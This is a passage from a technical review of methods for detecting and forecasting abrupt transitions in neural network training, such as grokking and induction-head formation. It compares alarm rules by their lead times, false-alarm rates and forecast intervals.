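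The same change can also look different in similar networks. Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer language model came closest to bigram statistics at step 900, as did the two-layer model. But in the one-layer model, step 900 was the second LLC boundary instead of the first, because the LLC had already turned and fallen between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not investigate closely why. A rule that treated the first plateau as the sign of bigram learning would have failed on the smaller model.

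An informal experiment shows a further problem, using toy networks that compress several features into two dimensions. The rank of their weights (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) can jump late in training, but only about a quarter of 20 runs with the same settings had a clean jump. In those runs the LLC was elevated at the jump but did not track the emergence of the features, which happened much earlier. The LLC also drifted about three times as much at a setting where no such jump occurs as at the standard setting. If this holds more widely, a detector that treats every large movement of the LLC as a transition will raise many false alarms.

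### Susceptibilities as a time series

A related measurement can show which part of a network changed and what kind of text it affects. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component of a network responds to a small shift in the training data. They estimate susceptibilities with the same kind of random sampling around a checkpoint used to estimate the LLC.

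The per-token susceptibility for one attention head and one token in a text is minus the covariance of two quantities across the sampled weights. The first is the rise in the network's average loss when only that head's weights change, and the second is the loss on the chosen token, compared with the average loss. The susceptibility is negative if changes to the head that raise the average loss also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict this token. A positive value suggests that the head works against the prediction.

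*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used these measurements to follow the language model of Hoogland and colleagues through training. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets 16 susceptibilities. The team mapped these in two dimensions at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were mostly mixed together. Later, tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed.

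The maps also revealed a previously unknown structure for predicting spaces and line breaks. Susceptibilities might therefore help detect transitions that nobody has studied. But the team found the structure by looking at the maps, and an automatic alarm would need a rule that works without knowing the pattern in advance.

Averaging the susceptibilities over known patterns of tokens gives a simpler time series. Wang and colleagues did this for eight categories, including word endings, numbers and induction patterns, and many of the averages changed rapidly between training steps 900 and 9,000. A sustained change in the average for induction patterns would suggest both a head to examine and a behaviour to test.

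So far, Baker and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have used susceptibilities only on saved checkpoints from finished runs. Neither study set an alarm threshold or measured a detection delay or false-alarm rate. Monitoring eight categories for 16 heads would produce 128 curves, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The curves are far from independent, because a single pattern shared by all the heads accounted for 99% of the variation at step 900 and 95% at the end of training. A joint threshold would have to allow for this dependence, and setting it would require susceptibilities from several negative runs.

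## Experiments on early warnings of grokking

Grokking is convenient for testing alarms because a small network can go through it in a few thousand steps, and one researcher can therefore train dozens of networks. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the loss curve's early oscillations, the gradients, the network's outputs and its internal representations.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

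In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether a run would grok, to save compute when searching for settings that lead to grokking. In one of their runs on addition modulo 97, a small transformer memorized its training data within 300 steps but took about 7,000 steps to generalize.

The team noticed that the loss curves of runs that grok tend to oscillate. To measure this, they filtered out the slow trend in the training loss, split the rest into frequencies with a Fourier transform and added up the energy. They did this for the first 400 steps of runs with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A heat map of the energies resembled one of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps.

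This suggests that the first 4% of a run contains a hint about its outcome. But the comparison is visual and uses no alarm threshold, so misses and false alarms cannot be counted. The learning rate and weight decay also affect both the oscillations and the chance of grokking, so the two maps could look alike even if the oscillations could not show which of two runs with the same settings would grok. Notsawo and colleagues note that large learning rates increase the oscillations without directly leading to grokking.

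### The commutator defect

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) instead uses a gradient-based quantity called the commutator defect. It measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. The calculation uses two batches of training examples, A and B, as follows.

1. From the current weights, take a small step that lowers the loss on A, then one that lowers the loss on B. Call the result θ_AB.
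2. Return to the original weights and take the two steps in the opposite order, which gives θ_BA.
3. Divide the distance between the two results by the product of the step lengths,

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the original weights and η is the step size.

Suppose a network has one weight w, currently 0, and the losses on batches A and B are (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)². With η = 0.1, stepping on A and then B moves w to 0.1 and then to −0.12. Stepping on B and then A moves it to −0.2 and then to −0.08. The results differ by 0.04, and the step lengths at the original weight are 0.1 and 0.2, so D = 0.04/0.02 = 2. If the gradients did not change with w, the order would not matter and D would be zero. The defect therefore measures curvature without computing the Hessian.

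Dividing by both step lengths can make D rise when the gradients shrink. If both gradients halve while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the results halves but the product of the step lengths falls to a quarter, so D doubles. Gradients usually shrink once a network has fitted its training data, so memorization alone could raise D. However, the curvature often falls at the same time and may cancel the effect.

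*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses the defect to trigger an alarm and tests this on two further tasks. Each reading is the median defect over five pairs of batches. The alarm triggers when a reading exceeds both 20 and ten times the baseline, the median of the first three readings. This rule can be applied during training. Each reading requires 20 gradient computations, so taking one every 100 steps adds roughly 20% to the compute.

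In the SCAN task, a network trained on 2,048 examples translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets reports how many brackets are open at each position. Xu varied the learning rate and counted a run as grokked when test accuracy reached 98% at three evaluations in a row.

On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm fired before grokking in 11 of those 12 and never fired in the other one. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked. The table of individual runs shows an alarm before grokking in all 15, though parts of the text give 14. The alarm therefore preceded grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, using the table's count.

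### The scaling law

Xu also reports that the lead grows as a power of the time to grokking. For SCAN the fitted formula is

lead = 0.149 × (event time)^1.18,

with an R² of 0.99, meaning that it accounts for 99% of the variation in the lead on a logarithmic scale. The exponent is above 1, so slower runs get a proportionally longer warning. Xu presents this as a way to predict when generalization will follow the alarm.

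But the lead is the event time minus the alarm time. If the alarm always comes early in training, the lead nearly equals the event time, and the two are bound to correlate. The individual SCAN runs show how much of the fit comes from this built-in correlation.

| Learning rate | Alarm, step | Event, step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 14,500 / 27,000 / 14,000 |
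| 0.0001 | 700 / 1,700 / 1,000 | 6,500 / 7,000 / 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 / 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,800 / 16,000 / 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 |

Suppose an alarm were raised at step 1,000 of every run, regardless of the defect. Fitting the same kind of formula to these 11 event times gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, so a rule that uses no information about the network would produce nearly the same scaling law.

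A fairer test is whether the alarm time predicts the event time. On a logarithmic scale, the alarm times account for 56% of the variation in event times, but only 34% without the slowest run. At a learning rate of 0.0005, two runs both had alarms at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.0001 grokked in the reverse order of their alarms.

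The formula can't predict when the event will happen either, because calculating the lead requires the event time. Solving it for a run with an alarm at step 1,500 gives two possible event times, about steps 4,700 and 29,000. For the slowest SCAN run, where the event came at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

The alarm came at 2.6% of the time to grokking in the slowest SCAN run and at 47% in the fastest. A user who sees the alarm therefore can't tell whether the run is nearly halfway to grokking or has barely started.

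The length of the lead also depends on the event criterion. In another analysis, Xu dated the event to the first step with 95% test accuracy. For the same seeds and alarm steps, the mean lead fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. At the highest Dyck learning rate, accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times in each run. One of these runs first crossed 98% at step 900, the step of its alarm, but did not stay above it for three evaluations until step 11,900, so its lead is zero by the first crossing and 11,000 steps by the sustained one.

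### False alarms and interventions

Xu trained six control runs without weight decay and reports no false positives, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. It doesn't give the defect's false-alarm rate, which depends on how many of the controls had an alarm.

The earlier arithmetic experiments suggest that this rate could be high. Xu trained networks on six operations modulo 97, four of which led to grokking. The defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 main runs on those four operations. But it also grew by a factor of 30 to 50 in the runs that never grokked. This exceeds the tenfold threshold, so those runs would also have triggered the alarm if the defect passed 20. A threshold above 50 times the baseline would avoid these false alarms but could miss some grokking runs, in which the defect grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Xu concludes that growth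 in the defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

Xu tested whether the curvature plays a causal role by intervening in training. Some interventions increased the defect, either by pushing the weights in the directions it revealed or by adding noise. Others suppressed the part of the gradient outside the few directions in which the weights mostly moved. Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on all tasks. Increasing the defect had no effect on grokking in modular arithmetic, while on Dyck both the push and the noise sped it up. On SCAN, mild noise sped up grokking, but with a large push the model did not grok within the training budget.

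Some of these effects are hard to judge because untreated runs also differ in when they grok. The SCAN run with added noise grokked at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for the untreated runs in that experiment, but untreated runs with the same learning rate in the main sweep had grokked by step 7,200. On Dyck, suppression delayed grokking from about step 2,900 to 4,500, but untreated runs with two other seeds took 4,400 and 7,500 steps. Suppression also removes part of every update, which could slow learning whether or not curvature matters. Even a signal with a causal role can raise false alarms if grokking also requires other conditions.

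Xu also found that a precursor of grokking on the Dyck task failed on SCAN. In a Dyck run that grokked at step 2,900, the weights' movement became less concentrated in one direction from step 600 onwards. On SCAN, the concentration kept increasing through grokking, so an alarm triggered by a fall in concentration would have come too late.

### The distributional-spectral residual

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) counted false alarms directly. Their detector looks for periods when a network's outputs no longer change in a simple, regular way.

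1. Every two steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This keeps track of the whole distribution, which an average would hide.
3. Divide the run into windows of 500 steps. Within each window, find the linear rule that best predicts each short stretch of readings from the one before. This technique is called dynamic mode decomposition.
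4. Use a simplified version of the rule to reconstruct the window from its starting point. The residual is the size of the reconstruction error relative to the size of the readings.

If one measured quantity took the successive values 8, 4, 2, 1, halving each value would give the next exactly, so the residual would be zero. With 8, 4, 2, 6, no single multiplier fits every step, and the residual is large.

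The alarm sounds when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose these values as a rule of thumb, without tuning them on the test runs. A live detector can use the rule if the baseline comes from early windows, but it can check the residual only when a window ends. Their typical grokking run reached 99% test accuracy at about step 3,400, when fewer than seven windows were complete.

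The rule was tested on modular addition with new random seeds. Five runs grokked and 12 did not. Runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalized early, were excluded. The table compares the chosen rule with two simpler ones that need only one window.

| Rule | Grokking runs with an alarm before the event | Non-grokking runs with an alarm | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
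| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The chosen rule thus had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. In the fifth grokking run, the alarm came 226 steps after the event.

These rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. The exact 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the true-positive rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. If the ten alarms were distributed at random among the 17 runs, at least four would fall in grokking runs 28% of the time. Counting the late alarm as a success lowers this to 7%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points would take almost 100 negative runs. Howe's study, by comparison, used 466 grokking runs.

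The same rule raised no alarms on another set of seeds, with five grokking and 11 non-grokking runs. Across both sets, it made four detections in ten grokking runs and raised six false alarms in 23 others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second set does not validate their threshold.

Another weakness is that the grokking runs in this experiment had a weight decay of 1, while the negative runs generally had less or none, and a developer knows this setting before training starts. A harder test would use runs with identical settings but different outcomes. Some runs without weight decay also generalize after more than 500,000 steps, so a "non-grokking" run of 6,000 steps may just have stopped too soon.

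The study also compared the residual with the total size of the weights using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. Guessing gives 0.5. The residual reached 0.93 on the 17 test runs. On a separate pool of 22 runs, ranking by the highest residual in each run gave only 0.41, while weight size gave 0.98. But weight decay shrinks the weights directly, so weight size may simply reflect which weight-decay setting a run used. When the team used other seeds to set both thresholds for a 50% false-alarm rate, the residual warned of three out of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, while weight size raised no alarms.

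A high residual seems to mark a sensitive period, since the same small random change to the weights disturbed test accuracy about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. Wang and colleagues also halved the learning rate after an alarm in ten runs, but this brought no reliable speedup and prevented one run from grokking. Halving it at a fixed or random step did not prevent any run from grokking.

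### The class-separation ratio

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, monitors how well the network's internal representations separate the possible answers. ILDR stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. In arithmetic modulo 97, each of the 97 answers is a class. For held-out examples, the program takes the network's last internal representation before the output layer, averages it within each class and computes

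ILDR = (mean squared distance between class averages) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class average).

Suppose the representation is a single number and there are two classes. If one class has examples at 0 and 4 and the other at 2 and 6, the averages are 2 and 4, and the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If training moves the examples to 0 and 2 for the first class and 4 and 6 for the second, the averages are 1 and 5, and the ratio rises to 16/1 = 16.

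The alarm triggers when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose the thresholds on one separate seed and kept them fixed in all experiments. The grokking event is the first evaluation with held-out accuracy above 95%.

In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR alarm always came before grokking, with a mean lead of 950 steps and a standard deviation of 250. It compares better with a clock than the commutator defect did. A clock set to the average alarm step, 4,150, would have the same mean lead but a standard deviation of about 470, because the time of grokking varies between runs. The alarm times account for 72% of that variation. The alarm helps predict when grokking will happen in this one set-up, although eight runs are a small sample.

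The time between the alarm and grokking varies greatly between tasks. It was 400 steps for addition and 2,900 for division, each in a single run. For combining permutations, the alarm came at step 5,400 and grokking at step 20,200, a gap of 14,800 steps. A user with a new task would need reference runs to estimate from an alarm when grokking will occur.

Golwala compared ILDR with two other signals. A fall in weight size came 450 steps after grokking on average in the eight runs, but 12,600 steps before it on the permutation task. A slow-moving average of the gradient signaled about 2,000 steps before grokking with some seeds and up to 6,500 steps after it with others. The thresholds for all three signals came from the same preliminary sweep.

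Because the baseline is set at step 3,000, no alarm can come earlier. When the network trained on 40% of the data, it grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50% of the data, grokking and the alarm both came at step 3,100, the first evaluation at which an alarm was possible. Golwala attributes the lack of advance warning to representations and accuracy improving almost together when data is plentiful. But the late baseline would have prevented a useful warning in either case. Choosing a suitable baseline step requires knowing roughly when grokking will happen.

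All eight runs in the main test grokked, and the study reports no false-alarm rate. Golwala suggests using the alarm to stop training early, which saved an average of 18.6% of the steps over five runs. But stopping 200 steps after the alarm would have left four of the five networks with held-out accuracy between 7% and 37%, and the other with 99%.

These accuracies also make it unclear whether ILDR gives more warning than the held-out accuracy itself. Random guessing among 97 answers would be right about 1% of the time, so an accuracy of 30% is already a clear sign that the network is generalizing. ILDR requires labelled held-out examples, and computing the accuracy on them takes little extra computation. An alarm at 10% accuracy might have come within a few hundred steps of the ILDR alarm. Much of the reported lead may therefore be the time accuracy takes to climb from its first visible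 rise to 95%.

Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm sounded. Raising the learning rate or the weight decay moved the mean grokking step from about 5,600 to about 5,000, while lowering them delayed or prevented grokking. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the speedup, since the untreated run with seed 42 grokked at step 6,400 in this experiment and at step 5,000 in the main test. No comparison group had the same changes made at a random step, so the experiment doesn't show that the timing of the alarm mattered.

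### How the three alarms compare

| | Commutator defect | Distributional-spectral residual | ILDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable during a run | Yes, from training batches | Yes, after each 500-step window, with an early baseline | Yes, after step 3,000, with labelled held-out data |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | Yes, carried over from modular arithmetic | Yes, by rule of thumb | Yes, chosen on one separate seed |
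| Negative runs | Trained, but no count of false alarms | 12 in the main test, with six false alarms | None in the main test |
| Grokking runs with an alarm before the event | 26 of 27 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 8 in the main test |

The bottom row can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tasks and event criteria differ and only the residual has a measured false-alarm rate. The residual's lowest-threshold rule also caught every grokking run, but it raised false alarms in 11 of 12 other runs. The defect and ILDR might raise fewer, but their published results are not enough to tell.

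A direct comparison on the same runs would be computationally feasible. Xu estimates that reproducing the SCAN and Dyck experiments takes about 24 hours on a single Apple computer. ILDR needs more compute relative to training. In Golwala's benchmarks, one evaluation took 82 to 136 milliseconds and a training step took 3.3 milliseconds, so evaluating every 100 steps would add 25% to 41% to the training time, which is still practical for networks this small. The comparison could include held-out accuracy and a fixed-step clock as baselines, along with runs that don't grok but have the same settings as those that do.

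## An experiment on forecasting induction heads run by run

The grokking experiments gave no usable forecast of when a run would generalize, and only one of them reported a false-alarm rate. In a single-author preprint, Howe set out to provide both a forecast and a false-alarm rate, first for grokking and then for induction heads in small language models. Howe pre-registered the main predictions and pass marks by publishing them in the project's own code repository before the data existed. This makes it harder to adjust a prediction afterwards, but no outside registry holds the plans.

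### Alarms on 466 grokking runs

The first half of the study uses 466 grokking runs from earlier work. Some networks learned modular arithmetic, and others learned to classify MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Many runs included interventions that changed the time of grokking by up to a factor of about 100.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes such interventions for addition modulo 97. One added a loss that encouraged the network to represent examples in the same group similarly. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks generalized when the groups matched the correct answers, compared with none of 20 when the groups were random.

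Howe compared alarms by their median lead, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs. Every training or test set had to contain at least five negative runs, because an earlier fit with only one had been meaningless. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45% even if none of the five sets off the alarm (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit).

On held-out runs with familiar training recipes, an alarm that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the wait for grokking. On fresh runs, the median warning was 18,000 steps, compared with a pre-registered pass mark of 5,200.

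When Howe fitted the alarms to ordinary MNIST runs and tested them on runs with interventions, the median lead of the weight-size alarm fell to zero. In ordinary runs, the total size of the weights is a good predictor of when a network will grok, so an alarm fitted to these runs goes off when the weights reach the usual size for grokking. Some interventions held the weights at sizes where an ordinary network never generalizes, yet these networks still grokked. The combined alarm also failed, because the weight-size condition that prevented false alarms in ordinary negative runs also silenced it in runs that were about to grok.

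The arithmetic experiments show that weight size may reveal little after such a change. Howe took the weight-size histories of 15 runs with the extra loss and imposed each one on an ordinary run by rescaling its weights at every step. None of the 15 copies generalized, although one of the originals had grokked after 9,800 epochs. An alarm that monitors only weight size would get the same readings from that run and its copy.

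An alarm based only on the content of the representations kept a median lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the changed recipes, but it was prone to false alarms. Howe added the condition that the weights must be within a range where generalization is possible. This range came from earlier experiments, not from fitting the alarm. The repaired alarm detected every grokking run, with a median lead of 12,400 steps. However, it depends on knowing how weight size affects grokking, and a developer would not have comparable knowledge for most capabilities.

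In one arithmetic collection, the networks in the negative runs had formed the right structure, but something else blocked generalization. These runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before they grokked, so no alarm could stay under the 5% limit.

Howe also tried a spectral probe that needs no labelled examples. It had a median lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed a pre-registered confirmation test, raising false alarms on fresh negative runs. The probe had mostly been detecting the interventions. If an intervention changes both the probe's readings and the chance of grokking, the readings will seem to predict grokking even if they contain no information about a particular network's progress towards it. The weight-decay settings in the study by Wang, Ying and Kanamori could have misled a detector in the same way.

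### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

For the language models, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and some passages repeat within a text. The distance between repeats varies. In an early version it was fixed, so a model could copy from that many positions back without using induction.

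The alarm sounds when any head in the first layer reaches a previous-token score of 0.10, which means that roughly a tenth of its attention goes to the previous token. The user therefore doesn't have to know in advance which head will become the previous-token head. The event being forecast is reaching the 2-nat copying criterion from the first section, an advantage that multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 7.4.

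Howe also trained 15 blocked models that could not learn induction, ten on the same language without any repetition and five with only one layer.

All 30 ordinary models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares the previous-token alarm with the best alarm based on training loss. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, which gave the loss alarm an advantage.

| | Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | Training loss falls to 2.077 |
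|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with event time | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Median lead | 975 steps | 50 steps |
| Shortest lead | 825 steps | −25 steps |

Neither kind of blocked run set off the previous-token alarm. In the runs without repetition, the score never rose above 0.061, although Howe had predicted that the head would still form. A model can learn this language from the current token alone, so without repetition, attending to the previous token doesn't help.

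### Why correlation alone rewards late detection

A rank correlation compares only the order of the runs. Suppose three models acquire induction at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000. Alarms at steps 5,000, 5,500 and 6,000 are in the same order, so the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if every alarm came one step before the event, or 1,000 steps after it. A rule that raises an alarm only when the event happens would therefore get a perfect score. Howe had pre-registered a comparison by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake.

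The lead time alone is also a poor guide to forecasting skill, because an alarm that always went off at step 4,700 would have given at least 950 steps of warning in all 30 runs.

The previous-token score predicts the event better than this clock because its lead is consistent. The event times varied by 1,750 steps, but the lead varied by only 300, so the alarm greatly narrows down when the event will come. Early signs in behaviour didn't narrow it down. A gradual improvement in copying preceded the sharp one, but its timing had a correlation of only −0.03 with the event's.

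### Forecast intervals

Howe used split-conformal prediction to turn an alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. The method calculates the margin from errors on past runs, without assuming that those errors follow a particular distribution. A basic version with 15 calibration runs works as follows.

1. Forecast each event by adding 975 steps to the alarm time.
2. Record how far each forecast was from the true event, ignoring the direction.
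3. Sort the errors. For 90% coverage with n runs, take the error whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For 15 runs this is rank 15, the largest error.
4. For a new run, forecast an interval that extends this far on either side of the alarm time plus 975.

If the new run is of the same kind as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 16. It has a 1/16 chance of exceeding all 15 calibration errors, so the interval has at least a 15/16 chance (about 94%) of covering the event. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and one set in 20 gives an interval that covers fewer than 82% of future events.

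Howe's intervals had a median width of 300 steps and covered the event in all 15 held-out runs. This first test was not fully blind, because the offset of 975 steps is also the median lead of all 30 runs, including the 15 held out.

Intervals based on the loss alarm also covered the events, but they gave only about 50 steps of warning. Conformal prediction quantifies a forecast's error but does not increase its lead time.

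### Blind tests on new configurations

The guarantee holds only for runs of the same kind, so it no longer applies when the model or the data changes. Howe therefore kept the whole rule unchanged, with the event predicted to occur 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on two new configurations.

| | Wider model, less repetition | New artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| Events inside the interval | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
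| Rank correlation | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| Median lead | 1,012 steps | 987.5 steps |
| False alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All 20 alarms came before the event. The intervals covered 19 of the 20 events, which is compatible with a true coverage between 75% and 99.9%. Howe notes that 9 of 10 is exactly the guaranteed rate, but the guarantee does not extend to a new language, so the result shows only that the lead between alarm and event happened to change little.

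### A language that sets off the alarm without induction

Howe then tried to make the alarm fail. In a new language, the next token also depended on one bit of information about the previous token, so attending to that token was useful even without repetition. Two earlier versions had not worked for this test. One was impossible to learn, so forming a previous-token head would not have helped the models. The other contained so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the training budget.

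In the final version, Howe trained ten models with induction blocked. The previous-token alarm still went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The alarm based on gradual improvement in copying was also unreliable, giving brief false alarms in two of the ten runs.

The repaired rule requires both signs to appear at the same evaluation. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten models that could learn induction, it ranked the event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

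The previous-token score can rise early in this language, so the timing of the combined alarm probably comes mostly from the copying signal. In the first language, that signal contained no information about timing, so the rule may work for different reasons in the two languages. It's hard to know whether it would work in a third.

### From a fixed offset to a proportional rule

To find out why the wait between alarm and event had stayed near 975 steps, Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the wait 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, a wait of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, so the fixed interval would end over 1,000 steps before the event. The first two blind tests had barely changed the pace of learning, which explains why the fixed offset still worked in them.

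The wait neither lasts a fixed number of tokens nor depends only on the total learning rate applied. If it lasted a fixed number of tokens, halving the batch size would double it and halving the learning rate would have no effect, while dependence on the total learning rate alone would produce the opposite pattern.

The ratio of the two times turned out to be more stable than their difference. In 80 runs from both kinds of language, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. This gives the rule

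event time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time.

Unlike the formula for the commutator defect's lead, this rule needs only the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of step 5,950. Nobody knows why the ratio is about 0.84. Howe suggests that different skills compete for the same weight updates, but has not tested this.

Howe found the ratio only after seeing the data, so it needed a separate blind test. The new interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. At a learning rate not used before, it covered all five events, which occurred at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time. There were no false alarms. Five successes out of five are still compatible with a true coverage as low as 55%.

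The new interval is also much wider than the old one, because it spans nearly the full range of the 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, a width of 1,250 steps instead of 300. In the original 30 runs, all the events fell within a span of 1,750 steps, so a user with past runs of the same kind would learn little from the new interval. It is more useful after a change of settings, because event times across the 80 runs differed by up to a factor of three.

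### The limits of zero false alarms

Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs and calls this rate certified. The rate is for the combined rule; the previous-token alarm alone raised false alarms in all ten blocked runs of the trap language.

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 33 runs is (1 − p)³³. This chance is 5% when p is 8.7%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, provided the runs are comparable. But they include different languages and architectures. For the trap language alone, with ten runs, the limit is 26%.

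The figure also may not hold for kinds of run that Howe did not build. The previous-token alarm raised no false alarms on 23 negative runs outside the trap language, which by the same calculation puts its false-alarm rate below about 12%, but in the trap language the rate was 100%. A new kind of negative run could likewise cause the combined rule to fail.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) trained 60 models on text that varied in how often an earlier token returned and how reliably the same token followed it as before. When 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Models just below this boundary would be a harder test than models that see no repetition, since they may begin to form the circuit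 without completing it.

### Predicting the time from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues also found that one can estimate when induction heads will form before training starts. Their formula uses only the batch size B (the number of texts per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per text):

steps to formation ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 2,800 steps. Three runs with these settings took about 3,200 steps on average. Doubling the batch size reduces the steps by 23% but increases the tokens by 55%, because each step processes twice as many tokens.

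The team fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights and found that model size made no significant difference. They dated formation by fitting three straight lines to each finished curve of induction scores and taking the first bend. That bend marks the start of the rise, whereas Howe's event comes when copying is already strong.

The predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This is partly because converting steps to tokens multiplies both by the same B × C, which varies widely between models. Cross-validation on the number of steps is a fairer test. For each of five splits, the team fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the other seven. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still very good for a forecast that requires no measurements during training.

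The formula gives the same forecast to every model with the same settings, so it can't explain why one of Howe's 30 runs acquired induction 1,750 steps before another. These differences are fairly small, since the slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, barely above the pre-registered minimum of 1.3 for the comparison to be worthwhile. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation was also only about 2% to 16% of the formation time. For induction, the settings therefore provide most of the forecast, and the previous-token score refines it.

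Forecasting each run separately would be more useful for transitions whose timing depends more on chance. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports a waiting time of 10,867 steps for a different abrupt transition, with a standard deviation of 3,349 over three seeds. Nobody has tested whether that transition has a precursor as regular as the previous-token head.

### Evidence from public checkpoints

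Howe also examined published checkpoints of models that others had trained. In three model families, at least one checkpoint had a previous-token score above 0.10 while the advantage from repetition was still below 2 nats.

| Family | Tokens at this checkpoint | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Tokens at first checkpoint with the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion |
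| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

This supports the order of events in larger models trained on real text. The checkpoints are too far apart to test the factor of 1.19, and they can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. All five Pythia models in the study acquired induction at the same checkpoint, as expected from their identical batch and context sizes. For these settings, the formula by Aoyama and colleagues predicts onset at about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. The induction score was still near zero at 1.07 billion tokens, so the prediction is somewhat early.

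*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) separately measured two of the Pythia models and found the same previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512, rising to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction followed within the same window. Both studies used the same published weights, so their agreement confirms the measurement but provides no evidence from new training runs.

The order also depends on how one defines the precursor. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* sets its milestone for previous-token attention at 30 heads that each give the previous token at least 30 times the attention it would get from a uniform spread. OLMo 1B had three strong induction heads at 23 billion tokens but didn't reach this milestone until 117 billion, so an alarm based on it would have been far too late. Howe's rule requires only one previous-token head, which is enough to supply an induction head with the information it uses.

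A capability can also fade after it appears. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens. An alarm that sounds only once would miss this drop, so a developer who wants to know what the model can do would have to keep measuring.

### Dependence on a known precursor

The forecasts cover only induction in two-layer models, and they work because earlier research had identified the previous-token head. The alarm also depends on the architecture. Olsson and colleagues altered some models to build the previous-token step into the attention calculation, as Barez and colleagues explain. These models can acquire induction without forming a previous-token head, so the alarm could miss the transition.

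Li tested whether mathematical properties of the heads' weights could show which head would become the previous-token head before it started to work. They could not, because the distinctive pattern appeared in the weights only when the behaviour did.

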